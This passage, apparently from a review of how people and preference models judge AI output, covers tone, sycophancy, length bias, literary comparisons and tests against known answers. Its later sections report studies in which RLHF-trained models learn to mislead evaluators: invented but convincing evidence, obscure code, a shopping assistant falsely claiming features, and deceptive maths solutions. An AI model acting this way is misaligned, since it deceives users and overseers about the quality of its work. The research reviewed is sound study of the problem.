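| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious outputs. By the researchers' count, those outputs had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers marked about one assertive output as wrong for every 11 that the researchers marked.

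The researchers' counts are imperfect because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 outputs in each style. With so few outputs, chance could explain much of the difference between 24.6% and 12.5%. Chance is less likely to explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in every style except the cautious one.

Assertive outputs also received slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious outputs received the lowest. The cautious outputs partly deserved their lower ratings, because models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% without the instruction. The error rates in the table exclude refusals. Across all the outputs, assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive.

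A confident tone could therefore give a model a small advantage over human writers with an ordinary tone, and a larger one over writers who say when they are unsure. This advantage would be hard to detect, because the judges would sincerely report that the model made fewer mistakes.

An earlier experiment in the same paper did include human references, and their rank depended on what else the annotators had to do. Annotators who rated only overall quality placed the references third, behind two of the four models, though the scores were close, between 3.49 and 3.79 out of 5. Annotators who first went through a list of possible errors placed the references last. The crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the references than in any model's output. No expert checked those marks, so the references may have been less accurate, or their writers may just have sounded less sure.

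Preference models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, five models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Subtracting the component linked to this bias from the models' internal representations reduced the bias in every model.

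Asking human judges about accuracy separately isn't enough to correct their judgements. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it had been written for a different prompt, although the mismatch doesn't make its claims any less true. Their poor overall impression of the answer had affected their judgement of its accuracy. Detailed scoring can also lose information. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Their direct comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while their scores against a detailed checklist did so 54.2% of the time. A better design would keep the overall comparison and have someone with enough time and knowledge check the facts separately. Researchers could also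 rewrite both texts in the same tone before anyone judges them.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether people and preference models reward sycophancy.

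The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. A model then wrote persuasive paragraphs that agreed with the user. To make these as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph above a truthful human-written reply 95% of the time. The human replies were single lines such as "I don't think that's right," with no explanation, so the result reflects their weakness as much as the appeal of flattery. The sycophantic paragraph usually lost to a model-written one that explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

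Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic paragraph with the truthful explanation. They usually chose the truthful one, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment measured whether a good argument for a falsehood could fool someone who didn't already believe it. People who did believe it might choose the sycophantic paragraph more often.

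Sharma and colleagues looked for the same tendency in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

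An effect of 6 points would be just enough to produce the 56% win rate of Anthropic's assistant over hired writers. But agreement could explain that result only if the assistant agreed with the user more than the writer did in nearly every comparison, and many requests express no belief to agree with. The paired rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues make this explanation even less likely. People showed no preference for the more flattering version, choosing it about 50% of the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Sycophancy could therefore produce a clear win over human references when a language model is the judge, but probably not by itself when independent people are.

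Preference models can still favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each of their five models could judge correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a single component, which had worked for length and hedging, failed here because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

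An easier correction is to start the conversation that the preference model scores with a request for truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy in the selected answers but did not eliminate it. Researchers can also hide the user's opinion from human judges and give them the facts they need to assess the answers.

### When these features are part of quality

Some of these preferences may be reasonable rather than biased. A longer answer may contain more information, a clear layout is easier to use, someone who knows the answer should say so plainly, and agreeing with the user is right when the user is right. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can reflect informativeness. In Fein and colleagues' test of hedging, the ideal judge ranks a direct answer above a hedged one when both are correct, and a hedged answer above a direct one when both are wrong.

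The reply is sound, but it justifies preferring a feature only when that feature comes with something the reader needs. The useful experiments test the feature separately from that benefit. Crowdworkers trusted assertive text although it contained at least as many errors, so greater accuracy doesn't justify their preference for confidence. The case against length is weaker, since correcting for it can also remove the benefit of extra content, as with the Reddit summaries. Correcting too much can produce preference models like those that favour short wrong answers. A fair report would give the win rate both with and without the length adjustment.

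The balance also depends on the task. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to get lower safety ratings. Extra detail that would improve an explanation of a hobby can do harm in medical advice if it comes with more mistakes.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Asking people what they want might help distinguish a bias from a considered preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used existing data from 1,396 people to compare what they said they valued with how they rated models' answers. The participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and they rated each answer from 1 to 100, giving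 29,347 ratings in all.

In the survey, participants said they cared most about helpfulness and factual accuracy, which they rated 90 and 89 out of 100 on average. The survey did not cover length. Yet of the 12 text features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. The gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings was typically 52 points, so length accounted for only a modest part of the judgement.

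Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. When they used simple properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factual content, stated priorities made no detectable difference on average. When they instead used other participants' impressions of the model that had written the answer, they found a clear link. People who valued accuracy gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as accurate.

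The participants were therefore at least partly right about their own values, because they rewarded answers that seemed factual. But longer answers seemed more factual to them, so a labeller can sincerely report choosing an answer for its accuracy when its length created that impression. Participants' stated reasons closely followed their perceptions and had little connection with the measured features, so a list of reasons would not reveal the influence of length.

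People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight, even when Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations. Researchers who want to know whether length is a bias may therefore learn more from a concrete question, such as asking each labeller how long an answer should be. Chen and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally, so they can't show that it caused the higher ratings. They also didn't check whether the answers were true, and the models they studied date from late 2023.

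### Preference and engagement

Readers also reveal their preferences outside experiments, by voting for some answers and ignoring others. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared such votes with what language models write when asked to attract them. They gathered 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Since a popular question brings more votes to all its answers, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

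When the models aimed for more engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The human answers that attracted more votes stood out mainly for emotional appeal and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. A statistical model trained on the AI answers predicted their intended engagement levels with a rank correlation of 0.95, but on human answers its correlation with the real levels was −0.07.

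In a separate test, 100 annotators saw 134 pairs, each with an AI answer and a human one. They picked which answer seemed more human and which they would rather like or endorse. The AI answer seemed less human in 93.3% of pairs, but annotators preferred it in 60.4% of the preference judgements (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%). In more than half of the pairs, then, they preferred the answer that seemed less human.

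The AI answers beat the human references even though any blinding had largely failed. If the annotators disliked machine-written text on principle, 60.4% would understate the appeal of the AI answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that asking both questions on the same screen could also have influenced the results. The human references were again written by people posting on websites, not by writers paid to produce the best possible answer.

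The models' heavy use of explicit reasoning doesn't appear to explain why annotators preferred the AI answers. When the researchers rewrote those answers to remove over-explained passages, the win rate rose to 67.4%, an increase within the margin of error. It should have fallen if annotators had been choosing the AI answers for those passages.

Nobody posted the AI answers online, so the study doesn't show that people there would ignore them. Votes also aren't a better measure of quality than a careful comparison, because an answer can collect them by being funny or by telling readers what they already believe. To find out whether the 60.4% figure holds for real readers, researchers would have to publish both kinds of answer under the same conditions and count the votes. That would mean testing on people who had come to the site for something else.

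## The same writing judged by experts and by general readers

The win rate for the same texts can also change with who judges them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of literary passages to 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, most of them working towards a Master of Fine Arts, and to 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total.

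The 28 writers also wrote the human passages, each up to 450 words long and in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. For each author, they had 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the new passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material.

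This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair blind, and no writer judged their own work. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that imitated it more closely.

### Odds ratios and agreement

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1−p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1−p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

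$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1 means parity, and values below 1 favour the human writers. Because the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, it makes the preference look stronger than it was. The trained readers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. But it corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time, so these readers picked the human passage not quite three times as often.

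The experts still strongly preferred the human writing. General readers preferred the AI passages for quality, choosing them about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82), but had no clear preference on style.

The trained readers also agreed with one another about quality more often than the general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If chance agreement is calculated from how often each group chose the AI passage, two trained readers agreed on about 77% of pairs, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers agreed on about 55%, compared with 51% by chance. The labellers in OpenAI's summarisation and web research projects agreed 72% to 73% of the time.

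### Training on better demonstrations

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, with prize-winning books as the demonstrations. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. The training data excluded the original passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate.

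Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human passages for the same author. The trained readers now preferred the AI on both questions.

| Model | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | AI chosen for quality | Kappa for quality | AI chosen for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 51% |
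| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 80% |

The trained readers' preference on quality is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval equivalent to a win rate of 52% to 63%. Their preference on style is much clearer.

The two halves of the table aren't fully comparable, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors. But when the researchers compared the two methods author by author, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate for quality in 24 of 30 cases, by a median of 13.4 percentage points. General readers made seven-eighths of the judgements behind that median, so it is weak evidence about the experts.

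Imitation of better human writing won the experts over. They had rejected the prose of the prompted models, which were commercial chat models already trained on human preferences. More training of that kind might not have helped, because ordinary preference data come largely from people whose taste may be closer to that of the general readers. The study can't test this, because nobody trained a model on the experts' own choices. But it does weaken the idea that demonstrations add little once a developer has enough comparisons. The Llama 2 team reached that view after looking at demonstrations written by paid annotators rather than by writers such as Nobel laureates.

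This result does not show, however, that the fine-tuned models surpassed the people they learned from. The models learned from famous authors but were compared with younger writers imitating those authors. No reader chose between a model's passage and one by Han Kang, for example. The models also had an advantage, since each had trained on an author's complete works while the human writers received 20 excerpts. That advantage matters most for style. On quality, the result covers only passages of a few hundred words, judged against the work of professionals in training who were writing in someone else's voice.

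*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same experiment with 131 general readers and the same 28 experts, so it is not an independent replication. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. The gap between experts' and general readers' judgments of quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

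These figures are more extreme than the 27% and 58% in the table, probably because they use the majority verdict of the three experts on each pair, so a two-to-one split counts as a full win. In the individual choices of the larger study, the gap between experts and general readers narrowed less, from about 30 points to 12, and remained statistically significant. The experts came to favor the AI passages, but less strongly than the general readers did.

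### Whether the experts recognised the machine

The experts may have rejected the prompted passages because they could tell a machine had written them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of those passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human passage. With prompting, an expert's odds of choosing a passage for its quality were about 7.5 times lower at the top of the detector's scale than at the bottom.

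This adds less than it seems to, because the detector separated the human and AI passages almost perfectly, so its score gave little information beyond whether a human or an AI had written the text. The factor of 7.5 is close to the 7.7 that the experts' odds ratio already implies.

A more informative analysis examined which features of the writing explained the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link, and three measured features together accounted for about 25%. After the model was fine-tuned, clichés explained almost none of the link. The experts were therefore partly reacting to a fault they would presumably have disliked in anyone's prose. The remaining three-quarters could come from faults nobody measured, or from experts marking down a passage once they suspected that AI wrote it.

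Readers give writing lower ratings when they are told that AI wrote it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports this effect from 16 experiments with 27,491 people. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) reports the same effect whether a person or a program actually wrote the text.

*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, separates the effect of a story's text from the effect of being told who wrote it. The published study's main experiment had 1,682 participants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and each read one of six short stories. Human authors wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote three on comparable themes. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), adds that ChatGPT based its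 stories on the human ones. The researchers told each participant that either a person or ChatGPT had written the story, and this was sometimes false.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, while the "human" label raised ratings by about 3%. If these effects are additive, a correctly labeled AI story would still score about 3% higher for quality than a correctly labeled human story.

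These are differences in average ratings, not win rates, and they come from only three stories per source. Many readers rated the six stories, so the averages for those stories are precise, but three other human stories might have scored higher than ChatGPT's.

In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

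A label effect of about 3% looks too small to explain why the experts chose the prompted passages only 27% of the time. But that estimate comes from general readers, and professional writers who feel threatened by AI might mark its writing down more. The experts could also have been better than the public at recognising AI prose, since claiming to know fiction is a weak test of expertise. The best test would have been to ask the experts to guess each passage's author after choosing, then compare their choices when they guessed correctly and when they didn't.

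Fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the clues that a passage was written by AI. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were AI-generated. Many were shocked that they had preferred the AI's writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some concluded that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. That view is coherent, but a blind comparison can't test it, because it implies that a machine's story could not be as good as a person's, whatever words it used.

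### Better judges or different taste

The gap can't be explained simply by general readers applying the experts' standard less reliably. Less reliable judging can move a win rate towards 50%, but not past it. General readers who shared the experts' standard would therefore have chosen the prompted AI passages between 27% and 50% of the time, but they chose them 57% of the time. After fine-tuning, they would have chosen the AI passages between 50% and 58% of the time, but they chose them 70% of the time.

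The general readers must therefore have been responding to something that the experts cared less about or disliked. Both groups' written reasons fit this. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

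General readers may judge writing by a different standard from experts, and that standard could still be worse. They may have been misled by smooth prose, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were by an assertive tone, and might change their minds on a second reading. Or they may simply like clear prose, in which case they made no mistake. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, because each reader chose after reading a short passage once. If general readers moved towards the experts' choices after more time with the texts, that would suggest the experts had noticed something the others missed.

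The experts' agreement doesn't prove they were accurate either, because they came from a small number of programmes that teach similar ideas of good prose. They had also written the texts that competed with the AI's, and although none of them judged their own passages, they judged work by people with the same training. General readers from another literary tradition might share neither group's taste.

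On style, it makes more sense to say that one group was more accurate, because readers could compare each imitation with the author's own passage. With prompted models, the general readers chose the AI passage 51% of the time and their agreement was low (kappa 0.10), roughly what we would expect if most of them couldn't tell which imitation was closer. The experts chose it 29% of the time and agreed more often (kappa 0.58). After fine-tuning, both groups clearly thought the AI passage was closer to the author's style. The claim that the fine-tuned models imitate an author's style better than trained writers do is therefore stronger than the claim that they write better.

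### What low agreement does to a claim of quality

Two nearly identical win rates in the study describe very different situations. General readers chose the prompted passages 57% of the time, and experts chose the fine-tuned ones 58% of the time. Kappa shows how those choices were spread over the pairs. If p is the overall win rate, the win rates of individual pairs have a standard deviation of roughly

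$$\sqrt{\kappa\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Among general readers, the share who would choose the AI passage typically differed from its average by about 14 percentage points from pair to pair. On most pairs it was between 43% and 71%, so few pairs had an obvious winner. Among experts, the typical difference was about 40 points, close to the maximum possible. Three experts would all choose the same passage on about 76% of pairs, compared with 27% if their choices were unrelated. The experts preferred the AI's passage slightly more often than the human's.

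The experts' 58% can therefore support a claim about quality by a standard they share, even if other people reject that standard. The general readers' 57% suggests only that the next such reader is somewhat more likely to choose the AI passage than the human one. The confidence interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 59%, which excludes an even split. But two readers drawn from the same group disagree 45% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of literary merit, and it would be misleading to tell a reader who preferred the human passage that the AI one was better.

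Readers may disagree because their tastes vary, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, or because people paid about $15 an hour read inattentively. Researchers could test this by showing the same readers the same pairs again some weeks later. Readers with settled but different tastes would repeat their choices, while inattentive readers would often switch. If inattention is the cause, attentive readers must prefer AI more than 57% of the time.

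When readers agree so little about what makes writing good, the average result should also depend heavily on which texts researchers choose, and other results do vary. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal blind test in which 964 readers rated AI stories above those of established fantasy authors, including Robin Hobb. But Appel, Malecki and colleagues found that 380 general readers were less absorbed by ChatGPT's stories than by students' stories, and the Florida researchers found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. Results may differ partly because the models have improved.

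In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-written ones. But buyers see covers, reviews and authors' names, and someone who generates a book quickly may spend little on editing and promoting it, so the sales figures don't contradict the blind tests. Still, a preference for a 450-word passage may not carry over to buying a whole book.

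## Tests against answers known to be right

When people approve of a preference-trained model's work more often, the work may have improved, or its mistakes may have become harder to spot. Researchers can find out which on programming problems and questions about a text, because they can check the answers. It is hard to tell with stories, since two readers can disagree about a story without either being wrong.

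The approval rate, A, depends on three quantities. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that judges accept, and F the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept. Then

$$A = cT + (1-c)F$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 55% of answers overall. Approval rises to 60% if the model starts getting two-thirds of its answers right, but also if the model gets no better and judges start accepting half of its wrong answers. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by checking the answers against an answer key.

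### Approval without improvement

The best-known test of this kind comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards:

- The *true reward* is what developers actually want. In this study it is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of an individual judge with limited time.
- The *training reward* is the automatic score that RLHF maximises, usually from a preference model. It is a cheap substitute for the human reward.

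The training reward tends to have the same weaknesses as the judges. A policy that learns to exploit the reward may therefore also fool people who were not involved in the training, even if nobody intended this.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

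Both policies had about 7 billion parameters and were first trained to imitate examples. The study compared each policy before and after RLHF, so it tests what RLHF adds to imitation. It doesn't compare either version with new human work.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two preference models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to train a preference model for programming, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness.

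The team hired 35 human evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them 3 minutes per answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each setting used 250 questions.

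| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific preference model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

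After training with the task-specific preference model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. Overall approval rose by only 6 points. But if half the answers were correct both before and after training, the approval and error rates imply that the share of wrong answers judges accepted rose by about 22 points, while the share of correct answers they accepted fell by about 10.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors judging output produced after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. The average increase in errors was statistically clear on reading (p = 0.003 with each preference model) and borderline on programming (p = 0.049). Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase either, because evaluators used the full 3 minutes on reading and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540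 for those written before).

The evaluators had only three minutes, though, and most people would need about 15 to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues found that these arguments had become more persuasive after RLHF. Both versions of the model invented evidence. Before RLHF, that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing.

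The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator see that the program missed a condition. The later model's program passed only 32.6%. The evaluator could not follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed all three.

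The team also trained policies directly on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval can therefore fail to rise when answers improve, as well as rise when they don't.

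### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in this study's code while trying to extend the work, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, both preference models scored arguments without access to the passage, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it. During RLHF, the code cut the text to 482 tokens, so the policy received only the beginning of each passage. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to pick the right answer.

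If a policy can't find the right answer and the model scoring it can't check the answer, the policy can learn little except how to persuade. When the critics reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the published starting policy chose B 88.5% of the time.

In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read. These flaws look less damaging because most descriptions were complete and a program has to work to some extent to pass two real tests. Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version of this task.

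They did correct the reading experiment that used the general preference model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the missing information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage produced most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the training score rose, so the new model or prompts must have removed the decline. This contradicts the critics' claim that the missing information entirely explained the original behaviour. A policy with accuracy near chance could also still gain more approval without becoming more accurate, which is what Wen and colleagues had reported.

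Neither run included human judges, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's mistakes were harder to spot. Suppose the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accept, rose as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still fall, from about 24% to 20%.

The original team replied that it had left the information out deliberately, because busy judges can't check every answer against a long document and the preference model was meant to have the same limitation. It added that many developers also shorten texts to save computing power, and that the team had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

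The point about busy judges has some merit, since even WebGPT's labellers, who had more time, did not research questions independently. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, because a model answering questions about a document normally has the document. The human evaluators could also look up quotations in the passage, while the preference model could not. The original paper presented its method as standard RLHF without explaining these restrictions. An appendix table omits the passage from the inputs of both the preference model and the policy, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

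Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

The human measurements still stand, because real evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these policies. But they support a narrower finding, that a model can learn to fool people without anyone intending it when its training reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. They don't show that RLHF usually does this when the policy and the preference model have the information they need, and the false positive rates of 65% or 70% are not estimates for such systems. The programming result is less compromised than the reading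 results, but it comes from ten evaluators, and its statistical significance is borderline.

### Satisfied customers with worse purchases

The reading experiment does not show whether a policy that has the correct information would still learn to mislead. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant that always had the full product details. The customer could not see them and had to ask the assistant.

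After each conversation, the customer chose one of three products or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer buys a suitable one for $500, the score is 0.8.

When the judge rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, RLHF steadily raised satisfaction while the purchase score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it.

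To remedy this, Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and its outcome, and gave the judge the result before it rated the assistant. Satisfaction and purchase scores then rose together.

This experiment avoids one of the main flaws in the reading task, because the policy could have told the truth. Its own weakness is that a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played both the customer and the judge during training, so it shows that a policy can learn to mislead a language model that can't see the facts. People might be more or less suspicious. The researchers also ran an online study, in which people were more satisfied and made better choices with the assistant trained on outcomes.

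*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace setting, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). In a test of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. These increases in misleading language are weaker evidence than wrong answers or bad purchases, because a vague sentence may not mislead anyone.

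Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions to school mathematics problems harder to check. They then trained a small model to predict whether a solution was right, and trained a larger model to write both correct solutions that the small model would accept and wrong ones that would fool it.

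During this training, people with limited time became better at checking the honest solutions and worse at checking the deceptive ones. The same method produced both effects, depending on which kind of solution the researchers rewarded. When a preference model rewards whatever looks right, a policy can increase its reward by making honest solutions easier to check or deceptive ones harder to check.

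### A model that reviews code

The studies so far show how approval can overstate quality. But in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a model trained by RLHF beat people on a measure tied to a known answer. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that wrote reviews pointing out errors in code.

Contractors created known answers by inserting subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recording what each bug was. They also checked that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. Other contractors reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. A second test used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already noticed.

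Contractors from the same pool compared the reviews without knowing who wrote them. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 62.8% of the time on natural ones. The planted bugs resembled those in CriticGPT's training data, and the natural bugs were easier for people because a person had already found each one.

CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. This is better evidence than the judges' preferences between reviews, because the judges had a description of the bug and only had to decide whether a review mentioned it. They agreed with one another more often on this than on which review was better overall.

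On natural bugs, however, CriticGPT's reviews contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human reviews. When one reviewer raises more complaints, the number of bugs caught can't show who reviews better, because a reviewer who objected to every line would catch every bug. People who edited CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT. Judges preferred the joint reviews to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time.

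Preference training only partly explains why CriticGPT beat the human reviewers. ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more planted bugs than they did. CriticGPT's final reviews came from a search over 28 samples, guided by a preference model and a bonus for raising more points, while each person submitted one review. McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked knowledge of certain code libraries. They described the reviewers as typical of the people who trained ChatGPT, and expected that some people could outperform the models.

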